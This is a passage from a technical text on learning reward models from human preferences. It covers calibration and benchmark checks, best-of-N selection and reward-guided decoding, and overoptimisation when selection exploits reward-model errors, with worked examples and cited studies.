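apart from logarithms, where $\beta$ describes how smooth the true reward is and $\alpha$ is a second regularity constant. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit. It is reassuring in principle but weak in practice. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, ten times as many comparisons reduce the bound by less than half a percent. Real reward models learn much faster, presumably because the reward depends on far fewer directions in the embedding.

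Sun and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers, the alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss mentioned earlier. Such a classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it was the preferred one of its pair, and the log-odds of that prediction serve as the reward. They used open-source reward models in place of human annotators and judged each learned reward by how good a response it picked out of 500.

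In tests with six language models and two datasets, classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley–Terry models. The rate of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when the rate was below 10%, but its performance fell more steeply at the higher rates. The simulated annotators made errors with exactly the logistic probabilities that Bradley–Terry assumes, so a wrong evaluation model can't explain the result. The difficulty must be estimation from limited, noisy data, and stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap. The comparison concerns only the order of responses, since the classifier's log-odds are not estimates of the returns.

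Comparing responses to different prompts, which also links the prompts' free constants, produced better rewards than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when raters saw the best and worst of ten. The most informative pairs probably differ in many features while leaving the choice in doubt, since two responses that are alike in every respect reveal little. This would reconcile the results with the theory in the same paper, which recommends pairs with similar rewards because near-certain choices reveal little about distances.

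### Checking a fitted reward model

The first check is the likelihood of evaluations not used in training. *Event2Reward* (2026), which learns rewards for a simulated robot arm, reports an average negative log-likelihood of 0.105 on held-out pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A value of 0.105 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.90 for the right answer, and the model chose correctly in 417 of 433 pairs. But success is easier to recognise than quality, and the held-out attempts came from the same ten tasks as the training data.

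Agreement with human preferences is usually lower and varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on prompts where people had picked a clear winner between two answers.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

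With 195 pairs, 57.3% is barely distinguishable from guessing, which a single average over all subjects would hide.

Held-out data must also be separate from the data used to choose settings. Afsharrad and colleagues report that learned thresholds predicted the exact grade for about 55% of their validation data but 29.7% of the test set.

Accuracy ignores confidence: tripling every return leaves it unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities much more extreme. Calibration measures whether those probabilities are right. The analyst sorts the predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar probability and computes

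$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in }B_m-\text{average prediction in }B_m\big|.$$

If raters choose the first response in 75 of 100 pairs where the model predicted 90%, that group has a gap of 0.15. The usual file format distorts this comparison because it lists the preferred response in a fixed position, which makes the observed frequency 1 in every group, even for a perfect model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred response second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* avoids the problem by adding every pair again in reverse order.

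Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the one correct answer out of four. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip makes such answers completely wrong. They leave open whether better calibration improves later training.

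Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on rankings. Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, and a model assigns probability 1/3 to each of ABC and CBA and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but its probability for every ranking is wrong, since each should be 1/6. A developer who uses rankings should therefore check the model's calibration on them directly.

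RewardBench 2 tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how useful its reward will be. It used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from one fixed language model. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. The developers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar performance. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the generator, or was trained on different prompts. When the base models differed, even reward models with top scores often failed to help.

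Two papers also found that benchmark results can be misleading. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same generator with two reward models of similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Both rewards rose steadily during training, but the generator improved with one and got much worse with the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark accuracy and by later performance. The rank correlation on its own benchmark was 0.26 for picking the best of several responses and 0.37 for PPO, and on two older benchmarks it was between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance, so this study is weak evidence either way.

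A change of generator is a likely cause of such failures, because a reward model that is accurate on one set of responses may not be accurate on another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this change as an estimation problem. It gives more weight to rated responses that the updated generator would produce more often, and retrains the reward model after every few updates. This improved results on summaries and chatbot replies. The method needs the probability that the original generator assigned to each response, and it can't provide evidence about responses that the original generator never produced.

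Some warning signs can be detected without new ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses that have unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. With a linear reward, the factor that multiplies $f$ in the pessimistic estimate measures how far a new output lies from the rated ones. The most direct check is to have raters compare new outputs from the generator that will be used with the reward, then compute the likelihood of their choices under that reward. About 400 such comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within 4.5 percentage points.

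## Pairing a fixed generator with the learned reward

In reward learning, a fixed generator can produce the sequences that people evaluate. It can also produce candidates later, and the one with the highest learned reward is selected.

### Data from any generator

Let $p_G(\tau)$ be the probability that a generator $G$ produces the sequence $\tau$. The joint probability of the sequence and its evaluation $e$ is

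$$p_\theta(\tau,e)=p_G(\tau)\,p\big(e\mid R_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

Taking logarithms and adding over $n$ evaluated sequences gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_G(\tau_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(e_i\mid R_\theta(\tau_i)\big).$$

Only the second sum contains $\theta$, so the generator's probabilities have no effect on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the analyst doesn't need to know them. One fit can combine conversations from an old version of the appointment system, a new version and a system that replies at random. For a robot, $p_G$ also includes the environment's response to each action, which drops out too. The generator may even learn from earlier evaluations, as it did in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, because the next sequence then depends on ratings already in the data, not on $\theta$.

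The argument fails if raters judge the source as well as the sequence, for example because they know which system is new, or if the rating affects whether it is recorded. Suppose every satisfied user leaves a score but only half of the dissatisfied users do. The likelihood then needs another factor for the probability of leaving a score, which depends on the return and therefore on $\theta$.

### Coverage

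Outputs from any generator are valid data, but some are more useful than others. For example, if the old appointment system always checked that it had understood the user, we can't learn from its logs what users think of a system that doesn't check.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage for a single prompt $x$. Let $\pi_0$ be the fixed generator and $\pi^*$ a better one that we would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

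$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A large coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. $C$ is 1 if $\pi^*$ and $\pi_0$ are identical. If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular response and $\pi_0$ gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the learned reward's average squared error on outputs of $\pi_0$. An error concentrated on one rare response hardly affects this average. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the reward for a response that appears once in 100 tries could be wrong by 0.5, because $0.01\times0.5^2=0.05^2$. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in the worst case. For coefficients of 16 or more, and any method of choosing a response, there are true and learned rewards for which the method loses at least

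$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with $\pi^*$. In the example that is 0.125, and generating more candidates can't reduce it. Real reward errors may be less unfortunate, but an average error says little about responses that the generator seldom produces.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

The likelihood doesn't depend on where sequences come from, so they don't have to come from a working system. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) let a computer invent behaviour for people to judge, so that a system can learn about dangerous situations without getting into them.

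Their method, ReQueST, starts by letting an agent act at random and fitting a generative model $p_\phi$ to what happens. The model predicts where sequences start and how each action changes the situation. The algorithm then searches for a sequence that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful an evaluation of the sequence would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence must be. The hardness result of Burchfiel and colleagues doesn't apply, because ReQueST designs single sequences and not policies.

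ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. One looks for sequences on which several reward models disagree, and another for sequences unlike any the user has already judged. A third looks for low predicted rewards, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour to the data. The last looks for high predicted rewards. If the reward model wrongly predicts high rewards for some bad behaviour, this search will tend to find it, and the user can correct the error before any agent acts on it.

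The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each reward model in the ensemble is a classifier trained by maximum likelihood to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed value, and the reward for a step is the average of the three values, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the labels. After each round of labeling, the algorithm retrains the classifiers and searches for new sequences.

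One experiment used a flat area with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. During training the agent started near the goal and rarely went near the trap, but in the test it started there. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. Two alternatives that used feedback only on behaviour from the training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe position, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

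The best degree of realism depended on the task. In the trap experiment, success required $\lambda=0$, which allows physically impossible jumps between positions. In a car-racing game, sequences that obeyed the learned physics worked best. Because Reddy and colleagues designed the trap experiment so that realistic sequences would fail, it shows what the method can do but not how often it would be needed.

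The experiments also used programs with access to the true reward in place of users. A program can label an impossible jump or a blurred image as easily as anything else. People may find such sequences hard to interpret, which would make their labels least reliable on the sequences chosen for being informative.

### Choosing among finished outputs

The simplest use of a learned reward leaves the generator alone. In best-of-$N$ selection, the generator produces $N$ independent outputs, the reward model scores them and the system returns the one with the highest score. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single output has a learned reward of at most $r$, and $F(r^-)$ the probability that its reward is below $r$. If no two outputs have the same reward, the output with reward $r$ wins with probability

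$$F(r)^N-F(r^-)^N.$$

Suppose a generator gives three possible outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. We draw two candidates independently and keep the one with the higher reward. The probability that both have reward 0 is $0.6^2=0.36$, and the probability that neither has a reward above 1 is $0.9^2=0.81$. The output we keep therefore has reward 1 with probability $0.81-0.36=0.45$ and reward 2 with probability $1-0.81=0.19$.

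Exponential reweighting changes the probabilities directly:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}.$$

This is the formula that modelled an expert's choices earlier. Zeng and colleagues explain that $\pi_\beta$ is also the generator that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$. The higher the temperature $\beta$, the closer the outputs stay to those of $\pi_0$ and the less the reward affects them.

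At temperature 1, the three outputs have weights 0.6, $0.3e$ and $0.1e^2$, or 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. The last column is the coverage coefficient, computed with the new distribution in place of $\pi^*$.

| Method | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
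| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Reweighting, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| Reweighting, temperature 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 4.60 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 4.63 |

Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither method's choices, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. Doubling all rewards doesn't affect best-of-$N$, which uses only their order, but has the same effect on reweighting as halving the temperature.

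A language model has too many possible responses for a program to compute the sum in the formula. The program can instead draw one output at a time and accept it with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. At temperature 1, the three outputs are accepted with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the program needs 3.4 draws on average. If the highest reward is unknown, soft best-of-$N$ draws $N$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The resulting distribution approaches that of exponential reweighting as $N$ grows.

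Each extra candidate helps less than the one before. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each reward by the probability $u$ that a fresh output for the same prompt would score lower. This puts all prompts on one scale, which raw Bradley–Terry scores don't provide. The best of $N$ outputs has an average $u$ of $N/(N+1)$, so going from one candidate to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, and going from 16 to 64 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.98. If the best output so far has value $u$, then $m$ further candidates improve it on average by

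$$1-u-\frac{1-u^{m+1}}{m+1}.$$

The expected gain from eight more candidates is 0.29 at $u=0.6$ but only 0.009 at $u=0.95$. Jacobson and colleagues generate a second batch only if this gain exceeds its cost, including the expected waiting time, which they predict from how long the first batch took. In simulations, the method reached the reward of ordinary best-of-$N$ at lower cost.

### Guiding an unfinished output

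Best-of-$N$ has to finish every candidate before it can reject any. Reward-guided decoding instead uses the reward while the generator is still choosing tokens. This requires a value for unfinished sequences, because the next token may matter mainly through what it leads to. The choice

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(V(x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big)$$

reproduces exponential reweighting exactly if the value of a partial response is

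$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb E\big[\exp(R/\beta)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where $R$ is the return of the finished response and the average runs over the ways in which $\pi_0$ might continue.

Suppose the first token can be A or B with equal probability. After A the return is always 1, and after B it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average return is 1 in both cases, but at temperature 1 A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 1.43, so guided decoding picks B 61% of the time. The uncertain option has the higher value because guided decoding can also steer the later tokens towards the return of 2.

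Estimating $V$ doesn't require new human evaluations. A developer can have the fixed generator complete many partial responses, score the results with the learned reward, and train a second network to predict $V$ from those scores. Applying the reward model directly to partial responses is riskier because raters judged only complete ones, so the fit provides little evidence about how accurately the model scores partial ones.

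Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, guide a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model with a small network that scores its internal state. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the algorithm shifts the token probabilities in the direction that would raise the predicted score. A single guided response was about as good as the best of two to four unguided ones on short texts and long answers, and at most as good as the best of two on explanations of recommendations. On news headlines, guided responses were worse than unguided ones. The small network had learned from finished responses, which may be why its guidance on partial ones was of limited use.

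### When more candidates make things worse

A search for the highest learned reward also finds the largest overestimates. Suppose 70% of a generator's outputs are poor, with a true reward of 0, and 29% are good, with a true reward of 1. The remaining 1% are also poor, but some feature of them causes the reward model to give them a 2. The model scores all other outputs correctly, so its average squared error is only 0.04.

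| Candidates | Chance of a misleading output winning | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at about ten candidates and then falls sharply. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. It comes from rare outputs whose rewards are greatly overestimated. If the true rewards and the errors are instead independent Gaussian variables with the same spread, half of the selected output's apparent advantage is real on average at every $N$, so more candidates always help.

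Best-of-$N$ limits the damage because it can't make any output more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the generator. The average squared error on the selected outputs is therefore at most $N$ times the average on the generator's ordinary outputs. In the example with ten candidates, the limit is 0.40 and the actual error is 0.38. Exponential reweighting has no such limit and responds to the size of an exaggerated reward. Its true reward is at most 0.64 at any temperature, compared with 0.88 for best-of-10.

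Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ gets worse as $N$ grows past a critical size. At the ideal $N$ it performs as well as any method can, but only under a strict form of coverage. They propose an alternative, based on rejection sampling, that doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves for its setting that the true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Its algorithm finds the peak but needs some measurements of the true reward, which in most applications means asking people for more evaluations.

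### A robot with a flawed simulator

The true reward is usually unknown, which makes over-selection hard to study. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, avoid this problem by deliberately introducing errors. A fixed model controls a simulated robot arm and proposes up to 75 short movements at every decision. A second simulator predicts the result of each movement and scores its progress and safety. The researchers made this second simulator wrong in one of three ways: the arm responded too strongly, the arm responded too weakly, or the predicted positions of objects were off by around 10 centimetres. The experiment didn't use a reward learned from people, but selection works the same way as it would with one.

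Over all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, but to 4.5% with the accurate simulator. The simulator's errors thus eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

Results got worse with more candidates on some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, so this drop by itself could be due to chance.

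Their evidence for the mechanism is stronger. They applied a rule that accepts only movements predicted to be safe, using the same saved decisions each time. The rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. A stricter safety rule can't prevent this, because the simulator predicted no violation for the unsafe movements.

Soft best-of-$N$ helped moderately. With 75 candidates and the best temperature tried, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% for the arm that responded too strongly, and from 48.7% to 53.0% for the arm that responded too weakly. Most of these gains disappeared when selection was very soft, and no temperature was best for all kinds of error.

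### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A pessimistic rule, like the one Zhu and colleagues analysed for linear rewards, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score. The difficulty with a neural reward model is measuring its uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features $h(x,y)$ on typical responses from the generator. If $P$ is the small network's prediction, they select the response with the highest

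$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-h(x,y)\|^2.$$

The small network predicts only familiar kinds of response well, so the penalty is largest for responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The fixed language model had three billion parameters, and the small network was trained only on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512 candidates.

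| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, other reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty clearly reduces the decline. But on the two harder benchmarks, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar response. This is stronger evidence that the reward model was unsuitable for those tasks than that pessimism works.

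Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 candidates was long and wrong, and it ignored the instructions on how to write the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Responses in the usual format are more familiar to the small network, whether or not their reasoning is better.

Larger versions of the small network predicted the features more accurately, but selection with their penalty was slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. The older technique that inspired the method, predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, did not improve peak accuracy.

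### A reward that can reject every candidate

Best-of-$N$ always returns something, even if every candidate is bad. The reward model can't warn of this if it has learned only from comparisons, because they don't determine the zero of its scale. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve the problem in the data. Raters see $J$ responses and may reject them all. The reward for rejection is fixed at zero, and the probability of choosing response $i$ is

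$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to reject every response. If two responses have returns of 1 and −1, a rater picks the better one with probability 0.67, picks the worse one with probability 0.09, and rejects both with probability 0.24. Maximum likelihood fits the reward as before, but returns now have a fixed zero for each prompt. A positive return means that a typical rater would accept the response. Responses to different prompts can both have positive returns and still differ in quality, because people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem.

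Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data, even when rejections are rare or very common. Leaving out half of the rejections would raise every estimated return by $\ln2$, or about 0.69, so a response with a true return of −0.5 would seem acceptable.

Their experiment used a small language model that continues film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and a program simulated the raters' choices with exactly the noise that the choice model assumes. As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward improved, but the number of prompts with an unacceptable winner that seemed acceptable rose from 104 to 210. For some prompts, the generator rarely produces a good continuation, so extra candidates mostly add chances to overestimate a bad one.

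Rho and Lee therefore raise the bar as candidates accumulate. From prompts on which the generator usually fails, they estimate the distribution $\tilde F$ of learned rewards and choose the threshold $t_N$ so that

$$\tilde F(t_N)^N=\tilde F(0).$$

The best of $N$ responses to such a prompt then passes as often as a single response would pass a threshold of zero. The threshold was 0.26 for four candidates and 0.75 for 32. The system generates 16 responses, stops if one passes, and otherwise generates 16 more. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Human raters are less consistent than the simulated ones, but letting them reject every response adds little work. The annotators of *HelpSteer2-Preference* already had that option, but its developers discarded those rejections before training.

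### Learning from the generator's own candidates

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models can choose texts that fit a particular user. They gave the generator examples of the user's earlier writing and scored each chosen text by its overlap with what the user had actually written. The best available candidate kept improving as the number of candidates $N$ grew to 64, but four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters mostly failed to find it. As $N$ grew, the quality of their selections stayed flat or fell on two of three kinds of task and improved only slowly on the third. On long answers, even the best of the four models never did better than a single random response. At 64 candidates, that model achieved less than 12% of the possible gain on eight of the nine datasets.

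Overestimation is only part of the explanation. These models had been trained to recognise generally good responses. Nearly all the candidates were fluent and relevant, so the models had to choose between them on style, which they had learned little about. A larger pool contains more responses that are good in general but wrong for this user.

The small network that Ma and colleagues trained on the generator's own candidates kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 64. It has 2.8 million parameters and predicts the overlap with the user's text by least squares. It also beat the general models on a different measure of overlap that was not used in its training, so it is unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one formula.

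Training one of the large reward models on the same candidates made it better still. A 30-million-parameter version of the small network achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's gain, depending on the dataset. So the data mattered more than the size of the model. With a fixed generator, one can usually collect such data, since the generator that the reward will later serve can also produce the candidates for rating.

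### Training the generator against a frozen reward

Selection changes which outputs a user sees, but the candidates still come from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning changes that distribution by making highly rewarded outputs more probable with each update. Each update builds on the previous one, and no factor like $N$ limits the total change. Over many updates, the generator can come to produce outputs that are absent from the rated data.

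A generator can also drift without any gain in reward. In *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), a language model, the generator, writes notes about a question and 50 passages, and a second model, the scorer, uses the notes to rank the passages by relevance. The researchers trained the scorer on notes from the original generator, froze it, and then trained the generator by reinforcement learning. The reward was the quality of the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 1, measured against known relevance labels. The frozen scorer restricts what the generator can achieve much as a learned reward would, although this reward is not learned from ratings.

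Over 200 updates, the reward stayed at about 0.60 with both GRPO and PPO, while the generator's divergence from its original version grew steadily, to about 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. On nine benchmarks, the resulting rankings changed by at most 0.15 percentage points.

Yan and colleagues suggest three reasons. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour outputs it could already produce, and notes that helped with one question didn't show how to write better notes for others. The scorer had learned from the original generator's style, so it couldn't make use of a new style. It was also imperfect, since even the best of eight sets of notes from the original generator scored only 0.684 on average.

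A single set of notes from the original generator, written with the most probable token at each step, scored 0.591. Choosing the best of eight sets raised the reward by 0.093, while 200 updates hardly raised it. But choosing the best set requires the relevance labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Training the scorer and the generator together still improved the rankings by 0.35 to 0.60 points over training the scorer alone. The drift did no damage in this study, but a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed it.

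The coverage coefficient roughly indicates when old evaluations are no longer enough. If a new generator has coefficient $C$ relative to the one that produced the data, $n$ old evaluations estimate an average under the new generator about as precisely as $n/C$ fresh ones. In the example with three outputs, 1,000 old evaluations are about as informative as 800 fresh ones for best-of-2 and 216 for best-of-10, and they would be about as informative as ten for a retrained generator with a coefficient of 100. This estimate is pessimistic when the reward is a sum of step rewards, because the result of Jia and colleagues then requires coverage only one step at a time.

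With a fixed generator, one round of evaluations can therefore remain useful for a long time. New ones are needed if the prompts change, or if $N$ grows so large that the winners are a kind of output raters seldom saw. Raters should then evaluate the winners, because a sample of ordinary outputs would rarely include the overestimated ones. If the generator is being trained, new evaluations are needed repeatedly, and no later than when the learned reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer outputs.

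### A generator that encodes its own reward

The formula for exponential reweighting explains why direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training and $Z(x)$ is the sum in the denominator. In the example at temperature 1, the logarithms of the three probability ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. They differ by exactly 1, like the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the missing constant is $\log Z=0.77$. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two of them, and nobody has to compute the enormous sum.

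The factorisation still holds for the data, because the compared responses come from a generator that is already fixed, often $\pi_0$. But training makes $\pi_\theta$ produce different responses, which the comparisons may cover poorly, just as with a separate reward model. Correcting a mistake also takes more work after direct preference optimisation, because changing the reward means training the generator again. A developer with a fixed generator can instead retrain the reward model, lower $N$ or add a rejection threshold.
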